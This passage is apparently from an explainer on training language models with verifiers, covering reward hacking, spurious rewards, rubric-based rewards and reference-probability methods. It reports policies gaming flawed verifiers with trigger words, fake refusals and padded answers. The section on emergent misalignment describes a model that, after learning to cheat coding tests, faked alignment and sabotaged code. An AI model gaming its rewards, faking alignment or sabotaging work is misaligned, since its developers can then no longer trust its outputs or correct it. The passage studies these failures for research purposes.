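How reliably an exploit earns a reward also matters. When the word "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the word and training was nearly normal. A right answer always earned a reward, so once the models could solve most sums, solving them earned more reward on average than using the word.

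After comparing many studies, Gupta and Joshi give a similar list of conditions: the structure of the error, the policy's initial behavior, the length of training, the limits on how far the policy can drift, and how much reward it can earn without exploiting the verifier. In one study they cite, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. Exploits can also take a long time to appear, so a short trial run can easily miss them. The LongCat prover got around its checker after about 80 steps, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments needed at least 700 steps to perfect their fake refusals.

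#### What occasional perfect verdicts do

When Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed verifier with a perfect one often enough to rescue training, the policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything the policy wrote, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. This works for a trigger such as "Certainly", which can precede a correct solution. It is less likely to work when the exploit replaces the answer, as when a policy trained to write essays refuses to write them.

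These experiments used simple arithmetic and flaws that the researchers designed. The pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model and for two other training algorithms, but real verifiers can have many flaws at once. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", OLMo collapsed, while Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and so never wrote the word.

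### Why random rewards sometimes work

In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though a reward chosen by coin toss has a $J$ of zero and should change nothing on average. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

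The original explanation is that training limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, and this limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. The random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel exactly, and the model's existing habits grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics, so reinforcing that habit would raise its score even if the rewards contained no information.

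*Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives evidence against code-writing as a general explanation for why uninformative rewards help. It found that random and other uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training. It argues that the benefit depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards lead the model to produce such memorised answers. It also tested rewards for wrong answers only and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On a benchmark the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

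*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this process inside the model and reports that particular layers switch it from reasoning to recall. However, the paper assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into its training data, which is part of what the experiment is meant to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that contamination is unlikely because its training data don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It also finds that random rewards combined with the usual limit mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Gupta and Joshi summarise a related argument that the bias from the limit is too small to teach anything, and that stronger models from several families can improve under random rewards.

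*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the model from the effect of the attempts it trains on. It gave two versions of OLMo-2, taken from different points in its training, the same attempts with the same random rewards. Over 16 paired runs, one version gained an average of 4.5 percentage points and the other 0.6. With attempts from another source, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Because both versions received the same attempts and rewards, the difference between them must come from what each had already learned. The gains also differed between the two sources, which shows that the attempts matter even when the rewards are unrelated to their quality.

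The studies use different prompts, models and settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The explanations are compatible, since a model could gain a little from better formatting, a little from more consistent answers and a lot from having memorised the test. If a new verifier improves a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark, researchers need a comparison run with random or format-only rewards to tell how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

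### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

The experiments above measure harm as lost accuracy on the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns to cheat its verifier also behaves worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned the tricks. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent, though the training had rewarded none of these behaviors.

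Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but not in agentic tasks. Preventing the hacking worked, as did using more varied safety training or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. A model told this still exploited the verifier, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other tasks. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learns about cheating, which a verifier's error rate doesn't measure. The researchers had deliberately made the tricks easy to find, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary verifier errors lead to the same outcome.

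## Why are some tasks called unverifiable?

A task is called unverifiable when no available verifier is accurate enough, practical to run at scale, and hard enough to game to be used for training. For example, a program can check a Sudoku solution in milliseconds, but none can confirm that a business plan will make money. Researchers often treat verifiability as a fixed property of the task, but it can change when someone builds a better verifier or when a policy learns to exploit one that currently works.

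### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, by contrast, takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

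Wei's law makes two claims. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Fast checking: a verdict takes a few seconds.
- Checking at scale: a verifier can check many solutions at once.
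- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the promising ones, has worked on problems like this. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. Wei's reasoning is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information.

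Most benchmarks mark an answer as either right or wrong, which seems to break the last condition. Wei replies that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. That average can be used to rank models, but GRPO compares attempts at a single problem, so if all eight attempts fail, the group still provides no training signal.

People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing a check in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of tests. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with a check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that a verifier can check only with privileged information, such as the correct answer to a competition problem. A developer can therefore train a policy on competition mathematics problems with known answers and still have no way to check its answer to a new problem.

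### Is the law more than a restatement?

Part of the law is close to true by definition, because Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment for reinforcement learning. If "verifiable" means that a good reward is available, verifiable tasks would naturally be easier to train on with rewards. "Proportional" also has no exact meaning, because neither verifiability nor ease of training has a unit.

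Someone could test the law by rating tasks for verifiability before training and then comparing tasks that are otherwise about equally hard. If AI regularly mastered the hard-to-check tasks first, that would be evidence against the law. Wei's evidence is weaker than such a test would provide. Most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare them with.

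InstructGPT looks like a counterexample to the law. Its contractors often disagreed and took far longer than a few seconds, yet training on their preferences worked well. A defender could answer that the reward model was fast and gave graded scores. This reply is fair, but it makes the law harder to refute, because after any success someone can point to a verifier that made the task verifiable.

The phrase "possible to solve" causes a similar problem. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. If AI never manages this, a defender of the claim can say that the task wasn't possible to solve. The claim can be proved wrong only if it covers tasks that people are known to be able to do, or if it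 has a deadline, as Wei's prediction about the next few years roughly does.

The law also leaves out how good the policy is at the start of training. Even a perfect verifier gives almost no training signal on a problem that the policy solves once in a million attempts.

A more serious omission is that none of the five conditions, including low noise, requires a verifier to stay accurate as training pushes the policy toward answers the verifier wrongly accepts. Its verdicts may track quality well on the answers a policy writes now but badly on those it writes after training, as happened when Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted anything containing "python".

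### What is missing in each case

People call tasks unverifiable for several different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Task | What is missing | Would more of the same checking help? |
|---|---|---|
| A poem | A standard that readers share | No |
| A business plan | The outcome, at the time the reward is due | No |
| A drug candidate | A quick and cheap test | Yes |
| A long research argument | Checkers with enough skill | Only against random mistakes |
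| An essay graded by a language model | A check that keeps working during training | Only for a while |

Two careful readers with unlimited time may still disagree about which of two poems is better. A program can check that a sonnet has 14 lines, but a policy trained on that check alone would learn to write 14 lines whether or not they were any good. Asking more readers gives a better estimate of what readers like on average, but it doesn't settle whether average preference is the right standard.

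Investors may agree to judge a business plan by its profit, but they won't know the profit for years. Even then, if a model wrote eight plans, the company would carry out only one, so nobody would learn how the other seven would have done. That plan may also fail because of a recession rather than its own flaws. A judge could grade all eight now, but The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* points out that a plan may be both persuasive and full of holes. Training on a judge's approval could make such plans more common.

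Researchers could in principle run a clinical trial on every drug candidate, but a single training step with as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1's would need 512 trials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use drug testing as an example of a bottleneck that faster AI doesn't remove, because regulations and safety risks make trials take years. They suggest asking what prevents more testing by computer simulation. A simulation could make the task trainable, but the policy would then learn to satisfy the simulation, including any mistakes in how it models the human body.

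A long research argument can be checked without waiting for an outcome, but few people may be able to check it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) summarises two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. More reviewers would average out some of this disagreement, but they wouldn't catch an error that none of them knew enough to see. Reviewers are also getting busier. Martin Monperrus notes that AI can now write a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours to review.

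In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace the missing skill. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A person would have needed about 200 days to read the original at one line per second without stopping, but Lean can check it mechanically.

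An essay graded by a language model can belong on the list even if the verifier appears to work. Developers may discover that a task is unverifiable only after they have trained on it. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained appeared to work until policies learned to win high grades with fake refusals. The researchers had tried a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but it didn't improve performance.

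### The label has moved before

At one time, no program could reliably tell whether a photograph showed a violin. As The Straits Times recounts, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li used an online labour service to collect many millions of human judgements about images, aiming for 1,000 photographs of each kind of object. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, came out in 2009. A program could then score an image classifier by comparing its answers with people's labels, and a few years later a neural network trained on ImageNet easily won the competition Li had started. This was supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the labels turned human judgement into an automatic check, much like an answer key.

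The ImageNet check was limited because it tested classifiers only on pictures of recognizable things. In a 2015 paper, a leading image classifier identified random static as a robin with more than 99.5% certainty.

Proofs in ordinary language are a more recent case. Answer matchers couldn't reward them, so training on proofs usually meant writing them in a formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2 then trained a judge that graded ordinary proofs well enough to train a very strong prover. This was possible because experts had supplied grades and researchers had found a way to test the faults that the judge reported, not because the proofs had become easier to check.

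In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts this pattern will spread to other knowledge work. Documents would come with a checklist, completed by several language models, showing whether the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. These checks probably won't all become reliable at the same time. A model can compare a factual claim with a source, but to confirm that an idea is new, it has to search everything people have written.

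Progress so far has come one kind of task at a time. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a universal verifier that would make reinforcement learning work in every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

A task can also become unverifiable again as models improve, because a verifier that catches most of a weak model's mistakes may miss most of a strong model's. The successes above all involved tasks where people largely agreed about what was correct. They are good evidence that cost and lack of skill can be overcome, but weak evidence about tasks like writing poems, where people disagree about what is good.

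### When there may be no fact to check

*Infinite midwit*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, argues that some tasks will never become verifiable. In its account, solving problems with clear solutions, such as finding a cube root, takes "objective intelligence", which people can train and validate. Vague problems, such as how to live a good life, need "subjective intelligence", which the essay claims nobody can train or validate. If this is right, nobody will build a better verifier for the vague problems, because they have no correct answers to check against.

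But training can work without a fact about which answer is best, as long as the verdicts differ between attempts in a consistent way. People's preferences can provide such verdicts. It is a fact whether most readers of a magazine prefer one poem to another, and a developer can find out by asking them. The policy would then learn to write what those readers like, which may not be good poetry.

The essay's evidence also counts against its strongest claim. It argues that readers can clearly tell something is wrong with machine-written prose after only a few sentences. Mowshowitz likewise calls AI models remarkably bad at writing, in the same newsletter that reports the Riemann proof. If readers can reliably notice such faults, a verifier could learn from their judgements. Making that verifier accurate and keeping the policy from gaming it are hard, but they don't require deciding whether beauty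 is objective.

The essay's view is more convincing when people agree on all the facts but want different things. Suppose someone asks whether to take a well-paid job far from their family. A judge can catch a wrong salary or a missed consequence, but two sensible advisers may weigh money and family differently. There is no single true reward, so neither adviser's approval can be called a false positive. A developer who picks one of them as the verifier is choosing which values the policy will learn. One answer may be right for the person who asked, but that standard is separate for each user.

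### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the hope for verifying difficult tasks rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this intuition comes from a biased sample. It holds for problems in NP, but those are roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so they don't show that checking is easier in general.

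Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program eventually halts or runs forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. Anyone who knew whether that program halts would also know whether the axioms are consistent.

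Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that this matters much for delegating work to AI. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, a worker can make one that is 12 inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

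Sending work back is even easier if the worker has to supply evidence. Nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but the person who made the number can show the two primes. In the halting example, the programmer could supply a proof that the program halts, and the customer would only have to check the proof.

Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. The verifier must then work on every possible input, while the adversary needs only one that fools it, and that input may look obviously fine. Christiano answered by applying the same idea again. Finding a security hole in a program can be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, so other AI systems could look for holes and people could check their reports.

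This answer is weak because confirming every reported fault doesn't establish that there are no others. The reports may stop because the program is safe or because the AI systems can't find the remaining faults. Christiano asked for examples of software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice them if they existed.

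Reinforcement learning is close to Wentworth's adversarial case, even if the policy has no intentions, because training makes any answer that passes the verifier more common. The experiments described earlier still give Christiano's suggestion some support. Sending back everything that isn't clearly right produces false negatives, but these usually do less harm than false positives, and the policy can learn to write answers that are easier to check. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also relied on reported faults being easier to confirm than to find. But the policies that Wen and colleagues trained wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's own tests and so looked right to that evaluator, and the rule doesn't catch wrong answers that look clearly right to the verifier.

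### How large the gap is now

Kapoor and two colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which they also took part. In the study, an AI agent received the central question of an unpublished research paper and had six days to work on it, with $3,000 for calls to the language model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

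The researchers did this for two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, with different software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain these failures, because the agents had a rough verifier in the form of AI reviewers and couldn't turn its criticism into better research. They submitted drafts through dozens of rounds of revision and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

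Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI-written work. The developers have since released stronger models. A comparison at one point in time also can't show that the gap is growing.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its results from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical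 arguments.

Estimates of overall progress can hide this difference. In a separate study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

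The pattern is less tidy in real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

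If checkability alone determined success, agents should do better at coding than at communication, because a program can test code but not the clarity of an explanation. But the figures are only weak evidence against Wei's law, because the coding tasks may have been harder and whoever judged the communication tasks may have missed more faults. The figures also measure how well agents perform rather than how easily developers could train them.

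*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The article attributes this partly to benchmarks favoring tasks that a machine can mark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that workplace tasks also depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals can change along the way. Slow progress at work therefore doesn't directly measure how much harder unverifiable tasks are.

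Everyday comparisons have a similar problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, contrasts a paid coding model that can restructure an entire codebase with a free voice assistant that gets simple questions wrong. The Decoder attributes much of the contrast to verifiability. But Karpathy also calls the voice assistant somewhat orphaned, so part of the difference comes from comparing a current model with a neglected one.

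Measuring the gap would require grading many open-ended tasks as reliably as a program grades code. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took experts days.

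## How can a model be trained where no good verifier exists?

To train models on tasks they can't check well, developers use a list of criteria, the probability of a reference answer, a vote among the policy's own answers, or a second model trained to judge or find faults. A vote adds no information that the policy didn't already have, but the other methods add some from outside. Much of what follows depends on how good that information is and how much of it reaches the reward.

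### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one vague question, such as whether an answer is good medical advice, with several narrower ones that a judge can answer with yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an attempt meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, this is ordinary RLVR.

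Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A short rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use for each category, might look like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller or asking a pharmacist | Important | 0.7 |
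| Avoids telling the person to stop taking warfarin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An attempt that suggests no alternative but meets the other two criteria gets 1.9/2.6 = 0.73. One that omits the warning but meets the other two gets 1.6/2.6 = 0.62. If only a complete answer could pass, both would get 0 and the policy couldn't learn that the first is better.

The real rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria each. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them from reference answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the attempts of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy did best when the judge was given the whole rubric and asked for one overall grade, instead of using the formula. On HealthBench, this policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on grades from a judge with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. Using the same generic criteria for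 every prompt worked less well because they missed what each question required.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. That can't explain much of the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a fixed answer.

#### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Training on a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. In the warfarin example, the judge might credit an attempt with the warning about bleeding when the attempt says only that ibuprofen can upset the stomach. Another attempt might meet all three criteria but also recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol. Even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion about doses. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

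One study of misapplied rubrics trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but took no part in training. On medical criteria, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time, and the strong one 92.1%.

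Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about 65% of the policy's new credits were wrong. The true share may be higher, since a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel agreed it was. This figure applies only to new credits, not to the whole reward.

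On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

Across all four runs, the researchers classified 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the attempt supplied only some. In 35%, the verifier credited something the attempt had left unstated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should therefore help with either verifier.

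Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training reward kept rising, so a developer could use the gap, but not the reward, to decide when to stop.

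#### When the rubric leaves something out

A strong verifier doesn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness ratings by 1.07 points. It lowered ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

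The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on what the answer left out. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and included more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

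The same policy's HealthBench score rose throughout training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight is on what an answer contains, so a policy can raise its score by including more. This is another reason for caution about the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues report.

#### Planting one bias at a time

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a single known bias in each run. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score if the attempt had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout.

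They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for medicine. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

The hacking began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In those cases, training reinforced the feature along with the good answers, much as it did with some of the trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments.

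Hacking that starts late can still do serious damage. On the instruction-following data, the policy didn't begin to exploit self-praise until step 478, so a trial run of 400 steps would have shown no problem. By the end of training, its score on a separate instruction-following benchmark had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without the planted bias raised it to 33.3.

#### Changing the criteria at every step

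A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criteria determine its reward at every step. Many rubrics also share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so one shortcut can raise the reward on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

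Dropping criteria reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the best score on a separate science test was 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Late in training, scores with dropout were 7 points higher on the science test and 2 points higher on the medical one. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough.

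Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between attempts made the results worse, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

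Dropout can make a shortcut less reliable, but it can't add a missing criterion. In the warfarin example, the dangerous dose would still go unpenalized, whichever criteria remained.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

For many questions in chemistry, law or economics, a reference answer exists but a program can't reliably tell whether an attempt matches it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, and a program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after that reasoning:

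$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference answer. Computing it takes one pass through the model, with no new text to generate.

VeriFree gives the same average reward as an answer matcher if only one string counts as correct. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads the policy to the right answer 30% of the time. An answer matcher gives it a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time, so VeriFree's updates are less noisy. VeriFree can also give different rewards to a group of eight attempts that an answer matcher would all reject, so the group still provides a training signal.

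VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, but gives this part of the update little weight when the reasoning makes that answer unlikely. Two earlier methods gave it full weight regardless, so if the reasoning concluded that 7 apples were left and the reference answer was 6, they would still train the policy to write 6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches a policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

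The VeriFree paper compared its method with training on the verdicts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checked answers against the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier, up from 59.8%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, both methods reached about 47%. VeriFree thus did about as well without needing to run a separate model, which the policy could learn to exploit.

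#### Why a correct paraphrase gets too little credit

Most answers can be written in more than one way. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would write "8/5" half the time and "1.6" 40% of the time. Both are correct, so it is right 90% of the time, but if the reference is "1.6", its reward is only 0.4, the probability of writing that exact answer. Equally good reasoning that used decimals might earn 0.8, so training would favour decimals. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly.

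Longer answers make this worse because they allow more paraphrases and because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the reference answer's token probabilities instead of their product, which is the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the tokens of a three-token reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one attempt's reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another's. The second product is five times the first, although only the probability of an unlikely first token has changed. The averages are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. Replacing the average with the product lowered the policy's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

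RLPR also subtracts the score the reference answer would get with no reasoning, so that easily guessed answers get little reward. This baseline is the same for every attempt at a prompt, so in GRPO the subtraction alone would cancel out. Any benefit must come from the next step, which sets negative scores to zero. Removing both steps lowered performance on TheoremQA by 2.7 points.

An average can understate a serious error. If the reference is a ten-word sentence that depends on the word "not", reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion may lower the probability of only that word, and the score then falls by about a tenth. Yu and colleagues see partial credit as an advantage in mathematics, where an answer of 199 is usually better than 1 if the correct answer is 200. But in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, accepting answers within 10% of the correct one stalled progress.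 When Yu and colleagues added their reward to a rule-based one on mathematics problems, the score on TheoremQA rose by 4 points and the score on another benchmark fell by 1.

Both methods replace the program or model that compares the policy's answer with the reference answer, but they still require reference answers to the training questions. Most of their tests use questions with short answers. An essay prompt has no single reference text, and rewarding the probability of one good essay would mostly teach the policy to imitate that essay.

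### Taking a vote among the policy's own answers

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model without an answer key. The model attempts each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

This can work because a model often gives the right answer to a question more frequently than any single wrong one. Yu and colleagues compare this method with others, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B.

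| Training method | MATH-500 | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 44.9 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 82.1 | 50.5 |
| VeriFree | 73.5 | 52.6 |
| Rules with an answer key | 76.5 | 54.7 |
| Trained verifier with an answer key | 77.0 | 54.8 |
| RLPR | 78.0 | 56.1 |

The policy trained with majority voting has the best MATH-500 score, partly because it trained on the MATH-500 questions, though not on their answers. The RLPR, VeriFree and trained-verifier policies trained on general questions. On the general benchmarks, the majority-vote policy did better than the untrained model but came last among the trained policies.

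#### How the vote goes wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can produce the wrong label. The policy's most likely answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, or it may be wrong.

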